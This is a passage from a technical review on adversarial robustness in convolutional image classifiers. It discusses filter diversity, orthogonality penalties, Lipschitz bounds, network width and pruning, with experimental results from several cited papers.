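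Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the main pattern in place. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the weights of an AlexNet and a ResNet-34 changed only slightly in direction during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their theory assumes that adversarial training starts from a network already trained on clean images, which makes small changes more likely. They expect a network trained on adversarial images from the start to avoid the mixture altogether.

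In this theory, interference can change while the number of features stays the same. The patterns are perpendicular, and there are no more of them than input dimensions, so they don't need superposition, but the standard network is still vulnerable. Adversarial training makes the weights less mixed without changing the number of patterns.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse a model that does contain non-robust features. Each class has a strong feature u in a few patches of the image and a weak feature v in many patches. A filter learns a mixture of the two:

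$$w \approx A\,u + B\,v$$

In their simulation, u appeared in one patch with strength 2 and v in 15 patches with strength 1. Early in training, the growth of A (for u) and B (for v) depends on the sum of the cubed strengths, which is 8 for u and 15 for v. Standard training therefore learns mainly v. An attacker with a budget of 1.2 can cancel v completely but can only reduce u to 0.8. Under adversarial training, B grew first until the network classified all clean test images correctly but none under attack. After about 150 epochs, B nearly stopped growing and A grew instead.

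In this account, the non-robust feature can remain in the filter but must become much weaker than the robust one. Like Elimadi's toy data, the model assumes that robust features are stronger than the attack and non-robust ones are not. Li and Li also tested real images, but they produced the "robust" test images by matching the internal activations of an adversarially trained network, so it is not very surprising that adversarially trained networks classified them well.

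### What a dropped feature would mean for filters

Dropping a feature removes a direction from the network's activations, but it can leave every filter with nonzero weights. In Elimadi's toy model, 30 features remained after 70 were lost. There were only 20 hidden units, so every unit could still be used to represent features. The weights on the 70 ignored inputs did fall almost to zero, because each feature had its own input. In a convolutional layer, the equivalent would be an input channel that no filter bank uses, which would raise filter sparsity.

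A feature that is spread over several channels can disappear without any filters becoming zero. Suppose one filter bank adds two input channels and another subtracts them, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the network stops using the difference, the second bank could shrink to zero, which would raise filter sparsity, or become a copy of the first, which would lower orthogonality. It could also learn to detect something else, and the filters might then look as varied as before.

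A layer can have more varied filters without representing more features. In a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3×3 filters, each filter bank has 576 weights, so all 128 banks can be mutually orthogonal. The layer could still represent several hundred features in superposition across its 128 output channels, or only a few features with several channels for each. The higher orthogonality that Gavrikov and Keuper found in deeper layers of robust networks is compatible with both cases.

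## Does filter diversity explain robustness?

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust networks have more varied filters in their deeper layers than standard networks. This could mean that variety makes a network robust, that robust training makes filters varied, or that a harder task does both. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Variety causes robustness | Pushing filters apart makes a network more robust, even if it never trains on attacks |
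| Robust training causes variety | Pushing filters apart changes little |
| A harder task causes both | A hard task without attacks also produces varied filters and robustness |

The evidence suggests that robust training causes filter diversity, perhaps because it is a harder task. Some methods that make filters less similar improve robustness slightly, but they can also limit how much a layer amplifies a perturbation, and that alone could explain the gains.

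Gavrikov and Keuper suggest how filter diversity could cause robustness. They think degenerate filters are the surplus subnetworks of the lottery ticket hypothesis, and that adversarial attacks activate these filters. They cite an earlier finding that adversarial images activate a network's channels more evenly and more strongly than clean images do.

It is not obvious why degenerate filters would be good targets. A near-zero filter shrinks the perturbation as much as it shrinks the image. If ten filter banks are identical, the useful signal and the perturbation both appear ten times. The mechanism requires filters that barely respond to clean images but respond strongly to perturbations, and the weight measures cannot identify such filters.

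### Varied filters without robustness

Standard ImageNet models show that varied filters are not sufficient for robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper describe these models' filter quality as exceptionally high, and their filter shapes barely differ from those of robust models. Yet the robust ImageNet models keep an average of 30.8% accuracy under attack, while models with standard training usually keep almost none. The study included few robust ImageNet models, but a few standard networks with varied filters and no robustness are enough to support this conclusion.

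Standard ImageNet models are also evidence against the idea that any harder task produces both filter variety and robustness, because they are not robust even though ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10. Task difficulty may still explain the variety, and the attacks used in training may explain the robustness.

High orthogonality is common in ordinary networks too. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Orthogonality Module*, measured the angles between filters in the layers of 23 pretrained networks. The angles clustered around 90° in all of them, although none had been trained with an orthogonality penalty. Part of the reason is that random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so even a layer of random weights can score 0.97 for orthogonality.

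### Robust networks with simple filters

Gavrikov and Keuper propose that better filter quality is, in theory, "necessary, but not sufficient" for robustness. If this applies to every layer, their own results contradict it, because the first layers of robust models are less varied than those of standard models. On MNIST, a network with only three working filters in its first layer can be highly robust, and Schmidt and colleagues improved robustness by replacing the first layer with two fixed thresholds.

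The claim could still hold for deeper layers, but comparing averages cannot show that it does. Some of the 71 robust models might have uniform filters in their deeper layers and still resist attacks well. A plot of each model's robust accuracy against its variance entropy would be an easy check, but Gavrikov and Keuper do not report one.

### Networks with frozen random filters

A better way to test for causation is to change the filters directly. Gavrikov and Keuper did something close to this with networks that keep their 3×3 filters at their random initial values. They took a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and replaced each convolutional layer with a pair of layers that they call an LC-Block, where LC stands for linear combination:

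1. A 3×3 convolution produces E times as many feature maps as the original layer. E is the expansion factor.
2. A 1×1 convolution computes weighted sums of these maps and returns to the original number of channels.

Nothing comes between the two convolutions, so the block acts as a single 3×3 convolution whose filter banks are weighted sums of the banks from step 1. In the frozen version, the network learns the weights of these sums but doesn't change the banks. With 16 input channels, 16 output channels and E = 8, it learns to combine 128 random banks into 16.

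Gavrikov and Keuper compared frozen networks with unmodified ones and with networks whose LC-Blocks were fully learnable, using four runs of each. The frozen networks became more accurate on clean images as E grew. They overtook the learnable LC networks at E = 8 and the unmodified network at E = 128, where they reached 91.89% and the unmodified network reached 91.60%. Their accuracy under attack also rose with E and eventually exceeded that of both other types.

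The variance entropy of the combined filters depended on the layer:

| Network | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Balanced, neither random nor repetitive | Low, with a few repeated patterns |
| Learnable LC-Blocks | Much lower than in the unmodified network at every E | Lower still, but rises with E |
| Frozen LC-Blocks | Almost random at small E, then falls to slightly below the unmodified network | Almost random at small E, then falls quickly but stays above the unmodified network |

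The learnable LC-Blocks provide the best evidence here that filter variety and robustness are linked. They can represent the same functions as ordinary layers, yet they ended up with less varied filters and did worse on both clean and attacked images. But the extra 1×1 layer also changes how gradient descent updates the weights, which could reduce variety and robustness separately.

The frozen networks fit the link between filter diversity and robustness less well. At E = 16 and E = 32, they had more varied filters than the unmodified network and about the same clean accuracy, but were slightly less accurate under attack. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that filter diversity only partly explains robustness.

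A bigger problem for the causal claim is that as E increased, the frozen networks became more robust while their filters became less varied. Higher entropy therefore cannot explain the improvement along this curve. The trend doesn't show that variety is harmful, because the filters at small E were almost random, which also counts as degenerate. Those networks were also less accurate on clean images, and a network that misclassifies a clean image will rarely classify the attacked version correctly.

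Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that random filters prevent overfitting by restricting which combined filters are possible, and they expect this restriction to disappear only with infinitely many combinations. Far fewer are enough. With 16 input channels, a filter bank has 144 weights, so linear combinations of 144 random banks can almost certainly produce any bank. A layer with 16 output channels has 144 banks at E = 9, and no layer in this ResNet needs a larger E. From E = 9 upward, the frozen network can represent every filter that the unmodified one can, so the differences at E = 16 and above must come from how training moves the weights.

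The attack was also very weak, a single step with ε = 1/255. PGD or AutoAttack at the usual 8/255 might well have removed the differences between the networks. Gavrikov and Keuper call the gains "more of academic nature", smaller than those from adversarial training and unlikely to persist under attacks with a large budget.

### Random filters under adversarial training

Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, ran a similar experiment and added adversarial training. They split every convolution of a ResNet into 3×3 filters that each process one channel and a 1×1 convolution that combines the results. They trained both parts in one version of the network and left the 3×3 filters at their random initial values in another.

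On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255, the networks with random filters were clearly more robust to the fast gradient sign method and to two-step PGD. Random filters may make an ordinary network slightly harder to attack, but the gap disappeared when both versions trained on adversarial images. That training used only single-step attacks, so the comparison is worth repeating with PGD at 8/255.

Cazenavette and colleagues also smoothed the random filters of ConvMixers, networks with large filters that each process one channel. Smoothing, which removes fine detail from a filter, left clean accuracy unchanged and increased accuracy under the largest perturbations by more than 25% in relative terms.

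Smoothing should make filters less varied. Take random filters with three weights, and replace each weight with half of itself plus a quarter of each of the other two. The average of the three weights stays the same, but every difference between them shrinks to a quarter. The variance along the three components was equal before, and now the first holds 89% of it:

$$\left(\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac13\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \left(\tfrac{8}{9},\ \tfrac{1}{18},\ \tfrac{1}{18}\right)$$

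The variance entropy falls from 0.48 to 0.18. Cazenavette and colleagues did not measure entropy, but their networks probably became more robust as the filters became less varied. Smoothness doesn't fully explain robustness either, because random filters seemed to be more robust than the fairly smooth filters that ConvMixers learn in ordinary training.

### Penalties that push filter banks apart

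If variety causes robustness, a penalty on similar filter banks should help. Kurtz, Bar and Giryes (2023), in *Group Orthogonalization Regularization for Vision Models Adaptation and Robustness*, added one to adversarial training. They divided the filter banks of each layer into groups and added this term to the loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{g} \left\lVert W_g W_g^{T} - I \right\rVert_F^2$$

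Each row of W_g is one filter bank in group g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero when all banks have length 1 and the banks within each group are perpendicular to each other.

They tested the penalty with two variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. TRADES keeps the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images close together, and FAT trains on milder attacks. They used either batch normalization or group normalization, which rescales groups of channels separately for each image. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, and AutoAttack, all at ε = 8/255. These are the results under AutoAttack:

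| Training | Normalization | No penalty | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | Batch | 52.45% | 53.14% | 52.33% |
| TRADES | Group | 49.72% | 50.66% | 51.56% |
| FAT | Batch | 43.62% | 43.71% | 43.39% |
| FAT | Group | 34.19% | 45.04% | 44.52% |

The gains with batch normalization are too small to mean much. The largest is 0.69 points, and the stronger penalty slightly reduced robustness. Kurtz and colleagues don't report the number of runs or the spread for these results, although they used three random seeds in their experiments on clean CIFAR-10 images. The best TRADES run with batch normalization also seems to contain an error. Its accuracy is 55.13% under PGD with 20 steps but 55.93% with 100 steps, although more steps should make the attack at least as strong. This 0.80-point discrepancy is larger than the gain under AutoAttack.

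The gains are larger with group normalization, but the jump of almost 11 points for FAT probably reflects a poor baseline. Without the penalty, that network had only 82.83% clean accuracy, compared with 88.17% with the weaker penalty and 88.6% for FAT with batch normalization. The penalty may have fixed a training problem that had little to do with attacks. The TRADES gain of 1.84 points is more convincing, though the resulting network is still less robust than the one with batch normalization and no penalty.

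It is also unclear how much the penalty changed the filters. Kurtz and colleagues used 32 groups, so a layer with 640 output channels has 20 banks in each group, and the penalty compares each bank with 19 of the 639 others, or 3% of them. Kurtz and colleagues attribute the gains to more diverse and less correlated features, but they do not report the orthogonality or variance entropy of the robust networks.

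Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical of such penalties in general. They tested existing ones on the classification of 3D point clouds and found no significant improvement over training with weight decay, dropout and batch normalization. On one dataset, accuracy was 86.0% without an orthogonality penalty, and 85.6% and 86.3% with two versions of it. The penalties sometimes made training more stable under difficult conditions, such as a high learning rate. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks, but more stable training could explain a result like the one for FAT with group normalization.

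*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reduces a different kind of correlation during adversarial training. It treats the weights as random variables, estimates how strongly they vary together, and adds a penalty that controls this correlation through the covariance of the activations. The paper reports that the penalty improves robustness both alone and combined with other training methods. It distinguishes this correlation from orthogonality, which concerns the fixed values of the weights. The results are therefore more informative about correlated activations than about varied filters, and a network can have either without the other.

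### Diversity in the classifier instead of the filters

A defence can use orthogonality without making any filters more varied. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2020) attach several linear classifiers to the end of one network, so that all of them share the same convolutional layers. A penalty makes the classifiers' weights orthogonal, and the network picks one classifier at random for each prediction.

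For a WideResNet-34-10 with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness at ε = 8/255, but the size of the gain depended on the attack:

| Attack | One classifier | Several orthogonal classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.48% | 86.20% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 51.81% | 53.33% |
| AutoAttack | 49.96% | 52.05% |
| Square Attack, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 73.88% | 83.00% |

The large gain under Square Attack is suspicious because this attack relies on the network's output scores, which now also vary with the choice of classifier. This noise may have caused the attack to fail. The AutoAttack result could be slightly too high for the same reason.

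Fang and colleagues checked for such problems with two adapted versions of PGD. One averages the loss over all the classifiers, and the other attacks each classifier separately. Neither lowered accuracy much below the PGD results in their main tests, so the gain of about 1.5 points under PGD seems real. With TRADES, however, the method reduced accuracy under PGD from 55.98% to 55.71% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.4 points.

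Orthogonality may not be the reason for the gains. Each classifier has 6,400 weights, and two random vectors of that size already have a cosine of about 0.01, so Fang and colleagues consider the orthogonality constraint relatively weak. They add a second term to the loss that rewards a large margin between the correct class and the others. A larger margin can make a network more robust without any diversity.

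### How orthogonal layers limit perturbations

Orthogonality can also improve robustness by limiting how much a perturbation grows as it passes through the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if a change of length ‖δ‖ in its input never changes its output by more than L‖δ‖. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* how this bound leads to a guarantee against attacks.

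Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. It can lengthen a perturbation by at most the largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖₂. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values. In a network with K such layers, the worst case is that every layer stretches the perturbation as far as it can:

$$L \;\le\; \lVert W_1\rVert_2 \,\lVert W_2\rVert_2 \cdots \lVert W_K\rVert_2$$

Let m be the margin, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score. If the vector of scores moves by a distance d, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2·d, which happens when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. An ℓ2 perturbation δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it cannot change the predicted class as long as

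$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With m = 1 and L = 1, the prediction is safe against every perturbation shorter than 0.71, which is more than the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. With L = 10, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than 0.07. Once L is known, the guarantee takes little compute, because a single pass through the network gives the margin.

Suppose a layer has two filter banks of length 1. If they are perpendicular, a perturbation of length 1 in one patch of the image produces a change of length at most 1 in the two outputs combined. If they are identical, the same perturbation can change each output by 1, for a combined length of √2. With 128 identical banks, the combined length can reach 11.3. A penalty that makes banks perpendicular and keeps their length at 1 therefore limits the growth of perturbations.

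A low Lipschitz constant alone isn't enough for robustness, because a network could achieve it by shrinking everything, including the margin. If the largest singular value of each layer is 1 but all the others are 0.5, most of the signal could shrink to about a thousandth of its original size after ten layers, while the bound on the Lipschitz constant would still be 1. An orthogonal layer has singular values that are all 1, so it neither amplifies perturbations nor weakens the useful signal.

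This explanation could account for some of the gains Kurtz and colleagues found, since their penalty favours banks that are perpendicular and of length 1. They do not report Lipschitz constants, so the explanation remains a possibility. Normalization layers could also undo the limit on the weights by rescaling the outputs.

A high orthogonality score does not guarantee a low Lipschitz constant either. If a layer has 128 random banks with 576 weights each, all rescaled to length 1, its score is 0.97 but its largest singular value is about 1.47. Twenty such layers could in principle amplify a perturbation more than 2,000 times. The growth can be greater in a convolutional layer, because patches overlap and so each pixel affects several outputs.

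The guarantee also depends on the type of attack, because under an ℓ∞ budget the ℓ1 norm of a filter bank matters rather than its ℓ2 norm. A bank with an ℓ2 norm of 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1 if it has a single nonzero weight, but 24 if it has 576 equal weights. An orthogonal layer could contain either bank. The robust models in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 argument explains their higher orthogonality only indirectly, if at all.

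### Certified networks with only a few spatial patterns

If orthogonality worked by making filters more varied, the best orthogonal networks should have varied filters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, show that the opposite can happen. They start by asking which filters on a single channel preserve the length of every input. For a filter with weights a and b on a row of pixels that wraps around at the ends, the squared length of the output is

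$$\sum_t (a x_t + b x_{t+1})^2 = (a^2+b^2)\sum_t x_t^2 + 2ab\sum_t x_t x_{t+1}$$

This equals the squared length of the input for every possible row only if a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0, so one weight must be zero and the other 1 or −1. Hu and colleagues prove the same for two-dimensional filters of any size. The only single-channel filters that preserve length are those that shift the image and possibly flip its sign. They look much like the single-weight filters in the first layer of robust MNIST networks, although those come from ℓ∞ training and have a different purpose.

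LipNeXt has no learned spatial filters. Each block moves some channels by one pixel in one of four directions, leaves the rest in place, and then mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix. Written as 3×3 filters, the shifts have only five shapes. If an eighth of the channels move in each direction, the filters' variance entropy is 0.56, lower than the average of 0.69 in CNN Filter DB.

Even so, LipNeXt had higher certified (provable) accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the improvement was up to 8% at an ℓ2 budget of 1, with networks of one to two billion weights. A network can thus be provably robust with very little variety in its spatial filters. This result is for ℓ2 perturbations and an architecture that learns only how to mix channels, so ordinary convolutional networks could still benefit from varied filters.

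Hu and colleagues also describe earlier certified networks whose layers have a limited Lipschitz constant but do not have to be orthogonal. In experiments, these layers became almost orthogonal by the end of training. Here, training for robustness clearly produced the orthogonality, probably because orthogonal layers allow the largest margins for a given Lipschitz constant.

Theory does not always favour spreading a layer's weights over many directions. Jin and colleagues build on an earlier bound for the difference between a network's robust error on new images and on its training images. Other things being equal, the bound grows with the square root of

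$$\Phi = \prod_{l}\lVert W_l\rVert_2^2 \;\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert W_l\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_l\rVert_2^2}$$

The product is smaller when the Lipschitz constant is low, but the sum is larger when the filters are varied. Each fraction is 1 if all the rows of W_l are copies of one another, and n if the layer has n orthogonal rows of equal length. An orthogonal layer therefore gives a weaker guarantee than a layer of identical rows with the same largest singular value. Such bounds are often far from the actual error, so this is no reason to avoid orthogonal layers. It does show that the theoretical argument for a low Lipschitz constant is separate from the argument for varied filters.

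### Testing variety on its own

After comparing robust and standard models, Gavrikov and Keuper asked whether improving filter quality during training could increase robustness. Nobody seems to have tested this by changing variance entropy alone. The orthogonality penalties also change the size of the weights, and freezing random filters changes how the network learns.

A cleaner experiment would train the same architecture with the same PGD attacks at 8/255 and add a penalty that raises or lowers the variance entropy of the deeper layers. It would keep each layer's largest singular value fixed to rule out the Lipschitz constant as the cause of any effect. Each setting would need several runs, because many of the reported gains are only one or two percentage points. If filter diversity causes robustness, accuracy under AutoAttack should rise and fall with the entropy. If diversity is only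 a by-product of robust training, a network with uniform filters should be about as robust, provided it can still learn the task.

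## Cost or protection: capacity, noise and the removal of filters

Repeated feature maps may reduce a robust network's capacity, because each copy occupies a channel that could detect something new. They may also protect the network from noise, much as repeating a message protects it. Carletti and colleagues conclude that redundancy leaves fewer effective channels, but they looked for it partly because engineers use redundant signals, such as error-correcting codes, where noise is a problem.

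One way to test whether filters are needed is to remove them and measure the loss in accuracy. In one experiment, removing half the filter banks in every layer of a robust network reduced its robust accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, so many of the banks seem to be surplus. Other experiments found larger losses, and removing filters is not quite the same as removing duplicate filters.

### What robust networks gain from width

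The argument that degenerate filters hurt robust networks starts from the fact that these networks lose clean accuracy and benefit from extra channels. Mądry and colleagues compared a simple ResNet for CIFAR-10 with a version whose layers were ten times as wide, using a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Standard | 92.7% | 0.8% |
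| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Simple | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The extra width added 7.9 points of clean accuracy with adversarial training, compared with 2.5 points with standard training. Robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. Width therefore mainly recovered clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, trained ResNet-18s of five widths on CIFAR-10, from a sixteenth of the usual channels to all of them. Robust accuracy rose from 34.40% at the smallest width to 49.31% at full width. The first doubling of width added eight points and the last only two.

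The WideResNet that led RobustBench for CIFAR-10 in April 2026 is also large, but it was trained on extra synthetic images, which makes it impossible to tell what width contributes. Lee and Chung found that a small robust architecture persistently misclassified far more training images than a larger one. This also suggests that capacity matters, although the two architectures differ in more than width.

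### Why a need for width does not prove waste

If many channels repeat each other, a network needs more channels to produce the same number of distinct feature maps. Redundancy could therefore explain why robust networks benefit from width, but so could the difficulty of the task. Mądry and colleagues note that a standard classifier only has to separate the images of different classes, while a robust one has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around them. This can require a more complicated boundary, and so more features, even if no two feature maps are alike.

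Redundancy is also strongest where channels are plentiful. Carletti and colleagues saw the largest effect in wide networks, and wide standard networks also have more redundant maps than narrow ones. Redundant maps would do the most harm in a network that is short of channels, so the redundancy looks more like spare capacity than the cause of a shortage.

A network may also need the width only during training. On MNIST, Ye and colleagues first trained a tiny network with two filter banks in its first layer and four in its second. It reached 98.25% clean accuracy with standard training, but adversarial training left it at 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, the accuracy of always predicting "1". A network twice as wide failed in the same way, while one four times as wide reached 98.15% clean and 91.38% robust accuracy.

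Ye and colleagues then pruned larger networks down to the smallest size during adversarial training. The network pruned from four times the width reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust accuracy, and the one pruned from eight times the width reached 97.31% and 92.16%. The smallest network therefore has enough capacity for a robust solution, but ordinary adversarial training rarely finds it. They tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, along with several optimizers. Only two combinations ever avoided this failure, and the resulting networks were much less accurate than the pruned ones.

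### Does repetition correct errors?

The simplest error-correcting code sends every bit three times and lets the receiver take a majority vote. If each copy has a 10% chance of flipping, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which happens 2.8% of the time:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

This works because the errors are independent. Averaging feature maps works in the same way. Suppose k copies of a map each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

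$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

With independent errors (ρ = 0), the error is σ/√k, so 16 copies reduce it to a quarter. At ρ = 0.9, the same 16 copies reduce it by only 5%, and at ρ = 1 they do not reduce it at all.

An attack on the image causes perfectly correlated errors in identical filters, because they all read the same pixels. If k filters have the same weights w, their average response to an image x with perturbation δ is

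$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

Duplicating a filter does not change how far an attacker can shift its output, because every copy receives the same altered image. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift the output of the edge filter (1, −1) by 0.063 whether the network has one copy or a thousand. Random noise in the image also reaches every copy.

Identical filters can help only if each copy's output picks up its own independent errors inside the network. Most trained networks have no such errors, since they compute the same output every time for the same image. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and noisy hardware do create them. Copies can help in those cases, but robustness to internal errors is different from adversarial robustness.

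### When near-copies can help

Filter copies that read different pixels can reduce the effect of an ℓ2 attack, for the same reason that smooth first-layer filters can, but they do not reduce the effect of an ℓ∞ attack. For example, the average of the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) has weights (0.5, 0.5), and an ℓ2 attack of size ε can shift its output by only 0.71ε, compared with ε for either filter alone.

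Carletti and colleagues' main results come from ℓ2-trained networks, so this could partly explain the similar maps they found. But a single filter with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives the same protection with one channel instead of two. As long as the ReLUs of both copies are active, any weighted sum of their maps equals the map of a single filter whose weights are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Separate copies of a filter can do something new only if their ReLUs switch at different points. For example, two maps from the first layer's thresholding filters, with different cutoffs, can together hold white pixels steady, which neither can do alone. Carletti and colleagues found that robust networks have more maps whose ReLUs are almost always on, but they do not report whether these maps are also the ones that duplicate each other. If they are, most of the copies are probably unnecessary.

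### Removing single weights or whole filter banks

Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller, and the network is usually trained further afterwards. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes larger units. In the pruning literature, "filter" means what is called a filter bank here, so "filter pruning" removes whole feature maps.

Removing single weights is a poor test of whether a network needs its repeated maps, because nearly all the maps can survive. Take a layer with 64 input channels and 3×3 filters, where each filter bank has 576 weights. If pruning removed 99% of the weights at random, the share of empty banks would be

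$$0.99^{576} \approx 0.003$$

Only 0.3% of the feature maps would disappear, and the others could still repeat each other. Real pruning methods don't choose weights at random and may empty more banks, but a high percentage of removed weights is a poor guide to how many maps remain.

Retraining also makes pruning results harder to interpret. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) notes that most research on the robustness of pruned networks combines pruning with adversarial training. The remaining filters can then learn to compensate for the removed ones. Such experiments show how many filters a network needs, but not whether the original network used the filters that were removed.

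### Robust networks with fewer filter banks

The method of Ye and colleagues alternates between two steps. The first trains the network on adversarial images while pulling its weights towards a pruned copy. The second updates the copy by keeping the largest filter banks in each layer and setting the others to zero. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

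| Share of channels | Trained at this width | Pruned from full width |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82.71% / 49.31% | – |
| 1/2 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
| 1/4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| 1/8 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| 1/16 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% |

Pruning reduced clean and robust accuracy by about the same proportion, whereas robust accuracy should have fallen faster if repeated maps mainly protected the network. With a quarter of the channels left, the network had lost 4.7% of its clean accuracy and 4.3% of its robust accuracy. With a sixteenth left, it had lost 22% and 23%. Robust accuracy had fallen slightly more with half the channels left (2.7% compared with 1.1%), but that difference is about one percentage point of accuracy.

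Ye and colleagues also found fewer near-zero weights in robust VGG-16 networks than in standard ones. This agrees with Gavrikov and Keuper's results for deeper layers and may explain why robust networks are harder to prune. In both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, removing whole filter banks did more damage than removing the same share of individual weights.

In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) used a simpler procedure, in which they trained a robust network, pruned it once and resumed adversarial training. Their ResNet-18 started at 82.84% clean accuracy and 49.40% accuracy under 100-step PGD.

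| Share removed | Single weights, ranked across the network | Filter banks, same share per layer | Channels, ranked across the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81.92% / 46.56% | 83.62% / 46.61% | 84.18% / 49.92% |
| 60% | 84.73% / 49.64% | 82.61% / 48.08% | 83.57% / 49.46% |
| 90% | 83.89% / 47.09% | 78.87% / 46.24% | – |

The channel method, which ranks channels by their batch normalization scale, removed 60% of them with no loss of clean or robust accuracy. The method that removes the same share from every layer did slightly worse. Small differences mean little here, since removing 30% of the filter banks seemed to reduce robustness more than removing 60% did.

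Some networks had fewer surplus channels. When Wang and colleagues removed 60% of the channels from a DenseNet-BC, whose layers add only 12 channels each, robust accuracy fell from 44.26% to 37.54%. The number of surplus channels seems to depend on the width of the original network.

Ye and colleagues found that large networks pruned to a smaller size were more robust than small ones trained from scratch, but Wang and colleagues found little or no advantage when they removed the same share of filter banks from each layer. The final network size may explain part of this difference. In Ye and colleagues' results, the advantage was 0.7 points at half width but 3.6 points at a sixteenth, where training from scratch is more likely to go wrong. Wang and colleagues did find an advantage for pruning methods that choose weights or channels automatically.

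### Does sparsity itself improve robustness?

Wang and colleagues argue that sparser weights make a network more robust. They start from a bound on how quickly the difference between two class scores can change:

$$L \le \lVert w_{\hat y} - w_k\rVert_q \prod_{j=1}^{d-1} \lVert W_j\rVert_p$$

Here w_ŷ and w_k are the last-layer weights of the predicted class and another class, the W_j are the weight matrices of the d − 1 earlier layers, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Wang and colleagues interpret the bound for p = 0, where the norm counts non-zero weights, and conclude that a network with fewer non-zero weights is more robust. But their theorem covers only q = 1 and q = 2, or p = ∞ and p = 2 respectively.

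They also infer from the bound that weights closer to zero make a network more robust. This is plausible only if the margin between the scores does not shrink too. Batch normalization can also undo the change in scale. The bound therefore only weakly supports the idea that zeros protect a network.

Another of their experiments suggests that the removed weights can still be useful when training has a good starting point, at least in VGG-16. They put the weights of a pruned, adversarially trained network back into the full-sized network and filled the gaps with the original random weights. After more adversarial training, a VGG-16 with 80% of its weights restored in this way reached 47.46% robust accuracy, compared with 45.16% for the pruned network and 44.68% for a full-sized network with normal adversarial training. For ResNet-18, the refilled network was only 0.2 points better than the normally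 trained one.

### Robust overfitting

During long adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls, even as the network improves on attacked training images. This robust overfitting can make pruning look more beneficial than it is.

*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports both the best and the final robust accuracy. Its method, Flying Bird, starts with a random sparse network. At regular intervals, it removes the smallest weights and restores missing ones where the loss gradient is largest. Flying Bird+ also adjusts the total number of weights, removing more when the network overfits and restoring more when it stops improving. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The best version of each network was chosen using a validation set.

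| Network | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 51.10% | 43.61% | 38.82 points |
| Flying Bird+, 90% sparse | 50.88% | 49.27% | 15.16 points |
| 90% of weights removed at random | 47.09% | 44.97% | 15.11 points |
| Smaller network with as many weights as the 90% sparse ones | 46.81% | 45.48% | 13.86 points |

At the end of training, Flying Bird+ was 5.7 points more robust than the full network, but when each was at its most robust during training, the full network was 0.2 points ahead. Even random removal appears to improve robustness if one compares only the final networks, although it lowers peak robustness by four points. Stopping training early would give the full network most of the same benefit.

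The results still show that a robust network can do without most of its weights if it keeps the right ones. A network that was simply made smaller lost 4.3 points at the best stage, while Flying Bird+ lost almost nothing. But Flying Bird+ removes individual weights, so its networks may have kept nearly all their feature maps. Chen and colleagues leave removing channels to future work.

Ye and colleagues chose the stage of training with the lowest average loss on clean and attacked test images, and Wang and colleagues chose the one with the highest sum of clean and robust accuracy. Because neither group simply used the last stage, robust overfitting probably explains less of their results. Robust overfitting can also affect comparisons of width, since larger networks have more capacity to overfit. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) compares WideResNets with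 width multipliers of 1, 5 and 10, and tries to prevent overfitting by halving the learning rate in every epoch after the 75th.

### What stronger attacks reveal

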